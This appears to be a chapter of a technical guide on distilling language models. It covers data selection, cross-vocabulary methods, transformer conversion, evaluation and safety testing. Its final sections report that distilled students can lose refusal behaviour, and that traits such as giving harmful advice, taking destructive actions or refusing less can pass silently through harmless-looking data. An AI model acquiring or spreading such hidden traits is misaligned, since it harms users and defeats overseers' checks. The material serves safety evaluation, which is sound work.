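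Teacher sentences were also more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers from DeepSeek's two students, but in the later parts of LIMO's answers they were more common in correct ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that distillation activates habits the student already had, and that not all of them are good, at least in a small model.

Some sentences may be classed as boosted partly because of how the researchers collected them. All the sentences come from the distilled student's own answers, so the student's probability for them will tend to be high whatever their origin. Text distillation can also produce boosted sentences directly, by raising probabilities that were already high enough.

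The link between teacher sentences and correct answers is also only a correlation, since an easy question might lead to both. So Liu and colleagues tested it by changing the training data. For each question, they had several solutions from the same teacher and picked the one with the most teacher sentences, a method Yan and colleagues later used. They compared this with picking at random and with an existing method that picks the solution closest to what the student would already write. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

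| Teacher | Student | Random choice | Closest to the student | Most teacher sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 base, 4 billion | 56.2 | 55.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 base, 8 billion | 60.9 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5 chat, 7 billion | 56.0 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3 chat, 4 billion | 74.0 | 74.6 | 76.4 |

Choosing solutions rich in teacher sentences raised scores every time, by 1.7 to 2.5 points, while choosing those closest to the student made almost no difference on average. As expected, students trained on the richer solutions also wrote more teacher sentences of their own on new problems. The first method also helped outside mathematics. With 10,000 science questions and nine candidate solutions to each, it raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on GPQA Diamond from 39.9% to 42.9%.

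These gains are modest, but the step takes fairly little compute. The table also suggests that other choices matter more. The two 4-billion-parameter students differ by about 18 points before any selection, because one had a different teacher and started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The method also favours long solutions, because it counts teacher sentences instead of measuring their share. Liu and colleagues tested simply choosing the longest solution, and it did slightly worse than their method.

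### Copying needless length

If the training set favors long solutions, the student writes long solutions too, and its user pays for every token. Reasoning models often write more than they need to, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 overthinks some simple questions. They selected solutions for correctness and readability, not brevity, so a solution that reached the answer early and then checked it five times could go into the training set.

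Silvestri and Cetin (2026) state in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* that students partly inherit their teachers' wasteful reasoning, but they rely on earlier research for this and don't measure it themselves. The smaller chemistry student described at the beginning offers some support, since it mostly stopped reconsidering after training on short explanations. It would be surprising if students copied short reasoning but not long reasoning. Students can even write more than their teachers. Yan and colleagues found that some of their student's answers reached the length limit, which was one and a half times the length of the teacher's.

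Silvestri and Cetin tested how much a model's reasoning can be shortened. They made two copies of a reasoning model, one frozen as the teacher and one to train as the student. The teacher writes a full reasoning trace and an answer. The student sees only the first part of the trace, cut at a random point, and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to the answer after seeing the whole trace. They tested one of their models, Qwen3-4B, which was itself a product of distillation, with limits on how many tokens it could use for reasoning before answering. The table below shows its accuracy at two of these limits. Each row is a separate model, trained on the same kind of problems as its test.

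| Test | 256 tokens, before | 256 tokens, after | 8,192 tokens, before | 8,192 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.7 | 86.3 | 94.5 | 93.6 |
| Number puzzles (Countdown) | 43.9 | 49.7 | 84.9 | 81.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 26.0 | 35.2 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Harder mathematics (Dolci) | 9.9 | 13.2 | 34.2 | 24.2 |

Much of the reasoning on school mathematics was evidently unnecessary, since after retraining the model could answer 86% of the questions with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. The retrained models also tended to write shorter traces when they weren't cut off, even though the training never rewarded brevity.

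On Dolci, the hardest set, however, the retrained model lost ten points with 8,192 tokens available, so at least some of the late reasoning there had been useful. The choice of training problems also has effects that are hard to predict. A copy retrained on school mathematics gained five points on Dolci at the same limit but lost five on MATH-500. A developer who wants a student model to write shorter reasoning should therefore measure its accuracy on both easy and hard problems before and after shortening its traces.

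## Transfer between different architectures and vocabularies

DeepSeek's R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while its students were ordinary dense models from other companies. DeepSeek couldn't have copied R1's weights into them because the dimensions of a model's weight tables depend on its design. A table from a model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers doesn't fit a model that uses 2,048. Even when the dimensions match, the 700th number in one model's token representation is usually unrelated to the 700th in a separately trained model's.

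Training on text generated by the teacher avoids this problem. Every language model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into the tokens of its vocabulary. A student can therefore train on any text its teacher generates, even if the student's developer knows nothing about the teacher's design.

### Moving a language by text alone

Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026), in *Kakugo*, used text to pass on 54 languages that have relatively little written material online. The teacher was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the students were copies of Granite 4 Micro, an IBM model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained one student per language, and the developer has to supply only the language's name:

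1. The teacher invents topics and everyday situations, then writes prompts about them in the target language. It also writes prompts about real web pages in that language, so the data isn't entirely generated.
2. The teacher answers the prompts, and the program saves its reasoning traces along with the answers.
3. The teacher translates up to 15,000 English conversations into the language.
4. The student trains once on all of this, which comes to between 23 and 77 million tokens.

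The table shows results for six of the languages. Translation scores use chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, and topic classification scores are percentages.

| Language | Translation from English, before | After | Topic classification, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maori | 11.3 | 36.7 | 49.3 | 68.2 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 10.4 | 32.3 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
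| Javanese | 27.2 | 43.8 | 72.6 | 83.1 |
| Amharic | 1.1 | 8.4 | 26.4 | 51.2 |
| Telugu | 40.2 | 40.3 | 86.6 | 86.1 |
| Bengali | 37.4 | 36.5 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

The students gained most in languages they had barely known, and almost nothing in Telugu and Bengali, which Granite already handled fairly well. Across all the languages tested, translation from English improved by an average of 13.1 points and reading comprehension by 9.9, but scores on a general knowledge exam rose by only 1.9. The students seem to have learned much more from the text about the languages than about the world.

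The amount of text mattered a great deal. With about 6.5 million tokens per language, the students translated from English slightly worse than the untrained model did. Devine and colleagues estimate that the full process costs under $50 per language. The process can't work for a language the teacher doesn't know.

### What text leaves out

Text leaves out both the teacher's probabilities and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Suppose a teacher reads a long contract and answers a question about it with a date. The student receives only the date. The probabilities would show whether another date was almost as likely, and the activations would contain some information about which clause the date came from.

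Activations are hard to compare between unlike models for the same reason that weights are. Some researchers train an extra component to translate between the two models' activations. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, point out that this makes the comparison only as reliable as the translation. Probabilities are easier to use, but each one is for a particular token, and different models can have different sets of tokens.

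### One number, two vocabularies

Llama 3 encodes the number 201 as a single token, while Qwen3 splits it into 2, 0 and 1. If Qwen3 is the teacher, its next-token distribution contains a probability for "2" but none for "201", so a Llama student's probability for "201" has no counterpart. The two models' token positions also no longer match after the number, because the teacher has used three tokens and the student one.

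The two tokenizers split most text the same way. *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) found that their vocabularies share 108,581 tokens, or 85% of the student's. When ordinary text was divided wherever both tokenizers had a boundary, 98% of the pieces were a single token for each model. But the exceptions can be the tokens that a task depends on. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 1,100 of Llama's two- and three-digit numbers fall outside the shared vocabulary.

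Suppose the text is "The total is 201", and the teacher gives "2" a probability of 0.9, then "0" a probability of 0.8, then "1" a probability of 0.5. (These figures are invented.) There are three main ways to compare the models here:

- **Shared tokens.** The developer compares probabilities only for tokens that both models have. "201" isn't one of them, but its probability still changes. The student's probabilities must add up to one, so training that raises the shared tokens pushes "201" down, just as truncating forward KL without rescaling pushes down the tokens left out.
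- **Sorted probabilities.** The developer lists each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and compares the lists. The teacher's 0.9 for "2" then becomes the target for whichever token the student rates highest, even if that token is "the". The student learns how confident to be, but not about what.
- **Aligned spans.** The developer finds the stretch of text that both models cover and multiplies the teacher's probabilities along it. The teacher's probability for "201" is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36, which the student can match directly.

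Tang and colleagues found that preferences can also transfer between model families. They used a strict form of the first method, comparing only token IDs on which both tokenizers agreed.

The simplest span method, approximate likelihood matching, compares the teacher's probability for "201", 0.36, with the student's and combines all other outcomes into a remainder, which is 0.64 for the teacher. CSD also compares alternatives that differ only in the last token. If the teacher gives "2" and then "0" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and gives "5" a probability of 0.3 after "20", then "205" gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.216. The same calculation covers 200 to 209, but not 301, because the teacher never ran on text beginning with "3". X-Token instead uses a table that links each student token to the teacher's pieces of it. The table starts with most of the weight on the first piece, and for this pair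 of models, training then adjusts the table's weights along with the student.

Yang and colleagues compared these methods by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on ordinary web text, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. The GOLD method in the table matches shared tokens directly and sorts the rest.

| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
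| None | 5.7 | 26.2 |
| The same text, no teacher | 14.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama teacher with the same vocabulary | 12.3 | 31.0 |
| Sorted probabilities | 12.7 | 29.2 |
| Shared tokens, rest sorted (GOLD) | 11.7 | 31.0 |
| Aligned spans | 16.1 | 31.9 |
| X-Token | 15.7 | 32.5 |
| Aligned spans with alternatives (CSD) | 21.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 teacher | 84.6 | 64.9 |

Comparing the teacher's and student's predictions badly can make the student perform worse than it would without a teacher. Sorting lowered the average below that of ordinary training, and GOLD lowered the mathematics score. In an earlier run by Sreenivas and colleagues with the same two models, the student scored 2.6% on GSM8K with GOLD and 10.3% without a teacher. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a Gemma student trained with GOLD scored zero on programming with both teachers they tried, probably because the shared vocabulary left out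 common combinations of punctuation and line breaks that Python programs need.

The best method closed only 20% of the gap to the teacher, while training on the same text without a teacher closed 12%. When CSD used only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, the average fell by just 0.6 points and each training step took half as long. The loss may be small because CSD keeps the probability of the dropped tokens in its remainder.

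### Gains over the teacher's own text

Wang and colleagues tested how much a teacher's probabilities add to training on text the teacher has written. They used three teachers and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student, which averaged 24.7% on six mathematics and programming tests before training. Their method works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, because the same text has the same bytes however each model divides it into tokens. The method adds each teacher token's probability to the target for the longest student token that the teacher token begins with. If the teacher gives "sunlight" 0.3 and "sunrise" 0.2, and the longest match in the student's vocabulary is "sun" for both, the target for "sun" is 0.5.

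| Teacher | Teacher's score | Trained on its text | Best earlier probability method | Byte method | Gap closed by text | Gap closed by byte method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4 | 33.8 | 35.3 | 39.0 | 21% | 33% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 63.0 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 41.5 | 27% | 44% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 | 38.7 | 4% | 34% |

The byte method beat training on text alone by 5 to 12 points. Some of that gain may not come from the probabilities, because the students trained with them also wrote their own practice text, as in any on-policy distillation. The table also shows only the best of three versions of the loss. With Wang and colleagues' default version, the advantage over text was 2.0, 3.7 and 7.4 points. Text also beat several of the earlier probability methods, so a developer without a well-tested way to match vocabularies may do better with text.

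Tokenizers group spaces differently, so the teacher's probabilities for indentation partly reflect how its vocabulary divides up blank space. A student that matched these probabilities accurately began to indent its programs wrongly, and the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%. Leaving out the positions that contained only spaces or tabs, about 3.5% of the positions in code, prevented this.

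The marker that ends a reasoning trace needed special treatment. It was one token for the student but three for one of the teachers, so a simple mapping would have taught the student almost never to stop reasoning. Wang and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the teacher's probabilities across the three tokens.

A developer can also remove the mismatch by changing the student's vocabulary. *TokAlign* (2025) replaced it with the teacher's and found that matching probabilities then worked significantly better than training on the teacher's answers. If the teacher's vocabulary contains all of the student's, the method in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives exact probabilities. For other pairs, no method is best in every case. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several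 methods, including its own, and concluded that the problem is still unsolved.

### Converting a transformer

Weights and activations can pass between different architectures if the student is built from the teacher. Developers do this to make transformers cheaper to run on long texts. A transformer's attention layers compare each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that work. Linear-attention and state-space models instead compress everything they have read into a table of fixed size, called the state. For each new token *t*, such a layer computes

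*S*ₜ = *F*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜᵀ*v*ₜ and *y*ₜ = *q*ₜ*S*ₜ

Here *S* is the state and *F* controls how much of the old state is kept. The key *k* labels the new information *v*, the query *q* is used to look up information, and *y* is the result. Attention layers also compute queries, keys and values, so the weights that compute them can fill the same roles in the new layer.

Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted Qwen3 models in five steps:

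1. They copied the query, key, value and output weights of every attention layer into a new recurrent layer, meaning one with a state. The model's other layers kept their weights.
2. They trained each new layer separately to reproduce the output of the attention layer it came from, with everything else frozen.
3. They swapped in the new layers one at a time and measured the damage. They kept a quarter of the attention layers, choosing those whose loss hurt recall most compared with common-sense reasoning.
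4. They trained the assembled hybrid to match the original model's next-token distribution on 1 billion tokens, using forward KL.
5. They fine-tuned it on another billion tokens with longer texts.

The whole conversion took 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of Qwen3's original training data. Mamba-in-the-Llama, a conversion from August 2024, used 20 billion, and the 2025 methods listed by Chen and colleagues used between about 7 billion and 400 billion. These totals don't measure the quality of the resulting models. Chen and colleagues report performance comparable to the original Qwen3 models. They say earlier conversions did well on short texts but badly on long ones, where the new design is supposed to help.

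*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) compared on-policy distillation with six earlier methods that trained on fixed text. The best of the six kept 68% of the teacher's accuracy at retrieving information from a text and 66% of its average reasoning score. With on-policy distillation, students kept all of the retrieval accuracy, and their reasoning scores were 83% and 93% of the teacher's.

### Why recall suffers

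A fixed-size state can hold a limited amount of information, and it loses exact details first. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) tested this on small models trained from scratch by hiding an item in about a thousand tokens of other text and asking the models to recall it. Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention design, recalled a word 99.6% of the time, a seven-digit number 38.4% of the time and a long random identifier 0.4% of the time. Ordinary attention scored at least 93% on all three.

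*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that raising the proportion of attention layers markedly improved recall but hardly changed general language modelling. A developer who checks a converted model only by its loss on ordinary text could therefore easily miss poor recall. The paper recommends one attention layer for every three to six linear ones. Chen and colleagues kept a quarter of the attention layers, which is at the upper end of that range.

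Better training recovers part of the loss. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that training changes raised one linear-attention model's rate of complete, correct answers on similar tests from 45.9% to 65.8%. On a slightly narrower set of the same tests, the improved model predicted 98.1% of the answer tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. Complete answers are harder to get right because an identifier has many tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

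## Testing what the student has and has not kept

A converted model can lose its recall of exact details while its loss on ordinary text barely changes. Other students can hide their losses just as well, because a developer naturally tests a student on the task it was trained for, where it is likely to be strongest. A better plan starts with that task and works outwards:

1. Test the trained task on new questions, including reworded ones.
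2. Test nearby tasks that need the same skills on different or longer problems.
3. Test unfamiliar tasks that the training data hardly touched, such as recalling facts.
4. Compare the student's answers with the teacher's, question by question.
5. Test safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

Developers should run each test on the teacher and on the student before and after distillation. Without the student's earlier score, they can't tell whether it lost a missing ability during distillation or never had it.

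### New questions and new wording

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, show that testing a student on its training questions can be misleading. They sampled 256 answers to each of 7,500 training questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, then trained the model on up to eight of its own correct answers per question. Its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on those questions, but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on 500 new ones. They then repeated the training with correct answers from a teacher, a copy of the model that reinforcement learning had improved. Accuracy on the new questions reached 74.2%, almost the same as the teacher's 74.8%.

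Rewording questions can reveal a similar problem. A developer changes the names, numbers or order of facts in a question, keeps the difficulty about the same, and scores both models on both versions. If the teacher drops two points and the student drops ten, the student probably depends on the original wording. The developer needs the teacher's scores for comparison because the new version may be harder.

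It also helps to train a control student on the same examples without a teacher. Ramesh and colleagues found that their smallest students gained about 10% over such a control, but on mathematics the gain shrank to 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. They also found that a student's performance could fall by up to 40% if its teacher had not been fine-tuned on the subject, so a poor score on the trained task may be due to a badly prepared teacher.

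### Longer problems

Because small mistakes compound, retention can fall as tasks get longer. Imagine that the teacher gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the student 97%, and that a single wrong step spoils the result. On a one-step task, the student's retention is 98%. On a 50-step task, the teacher succeeds 61% of the time and the student 22%, so retention falls to 36%. (Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which would slow the decline.)

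A developer should therefore test the student on problems of several lengths, because it may keep the teacher's ability on short problems but not on long ones. If the student fails on the long ones, the prefix test that Li, Guo and colleagues designed for use before distillation can also help locate the failure afterwards.

### Style without knowledge

In 2023, many people in the technology industry believed that open models could match ChatGPT cheaply by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text.

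About 70 crowd workers compared the student's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer, and rated roughly 70% of the student's as equal or better. Tests with known answers gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. One set of students trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, and the other on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test.

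| Model | Before | After the broad mix | After the targeted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

The broad mix made both students worse at recalling facts, while the targeted set closed 36% of the gap for the smaller student and 64% for the larger one. The broad mix also did not improve results on tests of general knowledge and programming.

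The students had learned style from the mix. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt contained a list 83% of the time, so the student had closed 97% of the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. The crowd workers evidently mistook confident, well-organized answers for accurate ones. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when used as a judge, so replacing human raters with a model doesn't solve the problem.

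Distillation from reasoning models has overturned part of Gudibande and colleagues' argument that imitation was a poor way to improve problem solving and programming, and that developers should build better base models instead. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student later closed most of the gap to R1 on AIME. Its training set had about 29 times as many tokens as the largest imitation set, consisted mostly of mathematics and code, and included the teacher's working.

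Gudibande and colleagues had already found that targeted imitation works, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. Their warning about facts has held up better than their warning about reasoning. Devine and colleagues' language students gained far more in translation than in general knowledge. A developer should expect gains where the training data is dense and test factual recall separately.

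### Confidence

Copying a teacher's style can also make a student seem more certain than it should be. In the ChatGPT experiment, the share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, while the students became worse at recalling facts. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on answers it lacks the knowledge to produce may teach it to guess.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, a developer groups answers by confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. If a student gives 600 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 with 60% confidence, of which 55% are right, its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage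 points.

Stanton and colleagues found that when they distilled ensembles of image classifiers, the student that agreed most with its teacher was always the best calibrated, but not always the most accurate. A student with low fidelity should therefore be tested for calibration even if its accuracy is good. This link is less certain for language models that write long answers, since their confidence in a token is not the same as their confidence in a conclusion.

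### Pass@k and rarely solved questions

Average accuracy can rise while a student loses its grip on the hardest questions. To detect this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a question with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The score on a test is the average over its questions. Kim and colleagues give an example with two models and three questions:

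| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 0.3% | 60% | 85% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Model A is better for a user who asks once, but Model B is better for a user who can make many attempts and recognise the right one, for example by running a program against its tests.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to test whether reinforcement learning adds solutions that the base model couldn't reach. The trained models did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 32-billion-parameter models on the Minerva mathematics test, the base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning seemed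 to make solutions the base model could already reach more likely, without adding new ones.

By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the student had learned new ways of reasoning from R1.

Kim and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter student from the same family on AIME 2025. With 256 attempts per problem, the student solved 21 of the 30 problems (70.0%) and its base model solved 17 (56.7%). The base model solved no more when given 512 attempts.

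Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues checked for this in their own experiments by reading solutions to questions that the base model rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions on a school mathematics test, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME 2024. Guessing probably explains only a few of the successes, but a lead of four problems is still small.

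Kim and colleagues also tested whether the student had gained from R1's reasoning methods or from new mathematical knowledge. They trained another copy of the base model on solutions from QwQ-32B, using only questions that the base model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. They expected these solutions to teach a way of reasoning but no new knowledge. This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model eventually overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

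The losses were among the 18 test questions that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts. The student trained on QwQ's solutions never solved seven of them, while DeepSeek's student never solved two. Chance could account for some of these losses, because an unchanged model with a 1 in 256 chance of solving a question would fail all of its next 256 attempts about 37% of the time. The counts are therefore better evidence that the QwQ student failed to improve on these questions than that it got worse at them.

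Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation lets a student reach new solutions only when it brings new knowledge. That may be right, but DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher and trained on 800,000 examples, while theirs trained on at most 30,000. The experiment therefore can't show whether new knowledge or the amount and variety of training made the difference. It does show that distillation can succeed without extending what the student can do, so a developer who relies on many attempts should measure pass@k before and after.

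### Why students disagree with their teachers

In Stanton and colleagues' photograph experiment, the student that outscored its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of the test images. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best student reached 86% agreement. A student of a different teacher often agreed with that ensemble nearly as much, so most of the agreement came from both models being right.

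A lack of capacity couldn't explain the disagreement, so the researchers looked for another cause. In the most revealing test, they measured how often a student agreed with its teacher on the images it had trained on. A small student network agreed with a teacher of identical design on 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000 passes.

The student could have matched its teacher perfectly, because it could have had the same weights. Stanton and colleagues therefore started students at different mixtures of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the trained student still disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement. Starting the student from the teacher's own initial random weights made almost no difference, with 77.1% agreement on new images compared with 77.2%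 from unrelated random weights.

The student's low fidelity to the teacher is mainly an optimization problem, because training has trouble finding the right weights. From most starting points, it finds a good classifier but not the teacher's. More varied data tells the student more about how the teacher behaves, but also makes the teacher harder to match. Stanton and colleagues found low fidelity in a text classifier too. Language-model students usually start from a trained base model, however, so the details may differ.

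Ramesh and colleagues gave language models six mathematics tests and measured how a student's performance correlated with its agreement with the teacher on final answers. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.63 and were statistically significant on two tests, where students that agreed more with their teachers tended to do worse. When the researchers compared the wording of the reasoning instead, the correlations were all weak.

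Another way to compare models is to look at which parts of a text they use. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from another family on the same 128 reasoning traces. For each model, they ranked the sentences in a trace by how much attention they received from later parts of the trace. On mathematics, the correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.70 before distillation and 0.78 after. Most of the similarity therefore did not come from distillation, which is another reason to measure the student beforehand.

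A developer should also run the teacher twice on the same questions and measure how often its answers agree. If the teacher samples its answers at random, the two runs will differ, and a student cannot be expected to agree with the teacher more often than the two runs agree with each other.

### Refusals and other safeguards

Evidence is mixed on whether students keep their teachers' safeguards. In the ChatGPT experiment, students produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. But Hartman and colleagues warn, based on two earlier studies, that distilled students often lose their teachers' safety training. Neither paper gives a refusal rate that a developer could apply to another student.

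The difference may depend on what the training data contains. The ChatGPT conversations included refusals, whereas a set of correct mathematics solutions contains none. The timing of the teacher's training matters too. DeepSeek's students learned from traces that predate R1's last round of reinforcement learning, so they could not have learned from those traces any safeguards R1 acquired in that round.

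Narrow training may also weaken safeguards the student already had, just as Thinking Machines Lab's model became worse at following instructions after training on company documents. A developer should therefore test whether the student refuses harmful requests, both before and after distillation. The tests should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, since a student that refuses everything would pass the first test.

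These tests need many prompts. A student that refuses 100 out of 100 harmful requests could still have a failure rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Repeated attempts also matter, and their effect is calculated the same way as pass@k. If a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time, a user who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### A scorecard with high retention and low fidelity

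The scorecard below gives invented percentage scores for a student that would look very good if its developer tested it only on the task it was trained for.

| Test | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Retention | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task, new questions | 80 | 40 | 76 | 95% | 90% |
| The same questions, reworded | 78 | 38 | 66 | 85% | 70% |
| Nearby task with longer problems | 60 | 20 | 36 | 60% | 40% |
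| Factual recall | 60 | 35 | 31 | 52% | −16% |
| Harmful requests refused | 96 | 90 | 72 | 75% | −300% |

The student answers 28% of harmful requests, seven times the teacher's rate and nearly three times its own rate before training. The 75% retention in the last row makes this damage to safety look moderate, so the failure rate is the better number to report for safeguards.

The trained task had 1,000 new questions. Comparing the two models' answers to each one gives:

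| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 640 | 160 |
| Teacher wrong | 120 | 80 |

The teacher and student gave the same wrong answer on 20 of the 80 questions that both got wrong. They therefore agree on 660 of the 1,000 questions, or 66%. A control student distilled from an independent teacher agrees with this teacher 65% of the time, and the teacher agrees with its own second run 90% of the time. So although the student is nearly as accurate as its teacher, it has kept almost none of the teacher's particular pattern of answers.

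When a customer replaces the teacher with this student, accuracy falls by only four points, but 280 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Any product that depends on the teacher's specific strengths needs new tests. The one advantage of low fidelity is that the models can check each other. When they agree, they are right on 640 of 660 questions, or 97%.

### Removing an ability before distillation

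A developer may want the student to lack some of what the teacher knows, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Unlearning is further training that tries to remove such knowledge from a model. The usual methods mostly hide it, and a short round of fine-tuning can bring it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distilling the model into a new network after unlearning makes the removal much more durable.

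They began with a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted ability. As an ideal teacher, they trained another model on the English data alone. They then trained two students to match this teacher's probabilities on both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other as a random network.

Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the new network took about as long as the model that had never seen Korean. The same happened with models that were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Two students can therefore give nearly identical outputs and still differ in which abilities a little training can restore, so a safety test for an open model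 should include fine-tuning.

In practice, nobody has the ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with the bilingual model after ordinary unlearning. One method, for example, trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it read Korean. They then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialized network, using the original mixture of text without labels. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and some came close to the model trained without Korean. Students were less resistant when their teachers had unlearned less well. In the arithmetic experiment, the method that produced the less resistant student had left its teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for another method.

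Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

*θ*′ = (1 − α)*θ* + αβ*N*

where *θ* is the unlearned model's weights, *N* is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the result is a random network. More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a developer to check all of it.

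The results were less impressive when Lee and colleagues applied the method to a real model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and tested its knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons. Relearning became harder, but the model's score on MMLU was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. They suspect they trained too little, since the text they used for the repair equaled only 0.015% of the original training data.

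The finding applies to students that start from random or heavily damaged weights. Most language-model students start from a base model that has its own abilities, and the bilingual experiment shows that copying a teacher's outputs doesn't remove them. Students can also acquire some of a teacher's traits from data that doesn't appear to express those traits.

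## Checking whether unwanted traits passed through harmless data

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that doesn't express it. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment and used the same method to pass on tendencies to give harmful advice, take destructive actions and refuse less often.

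### The number experiment

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran the basic experiment on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. It has five steps:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that it reads before every request. One example begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model is the teacher.
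2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers 30,000 times.
3. A filter discards every reply that isn't a list of numbers in the requested format. The researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. A copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on those numbers. This is the student.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Researchers also train a control student in the same way, but on numbers the model generated without the instruction to prefer owls. If the first student names owls more often than the control does, the preference must have come from the teacher.

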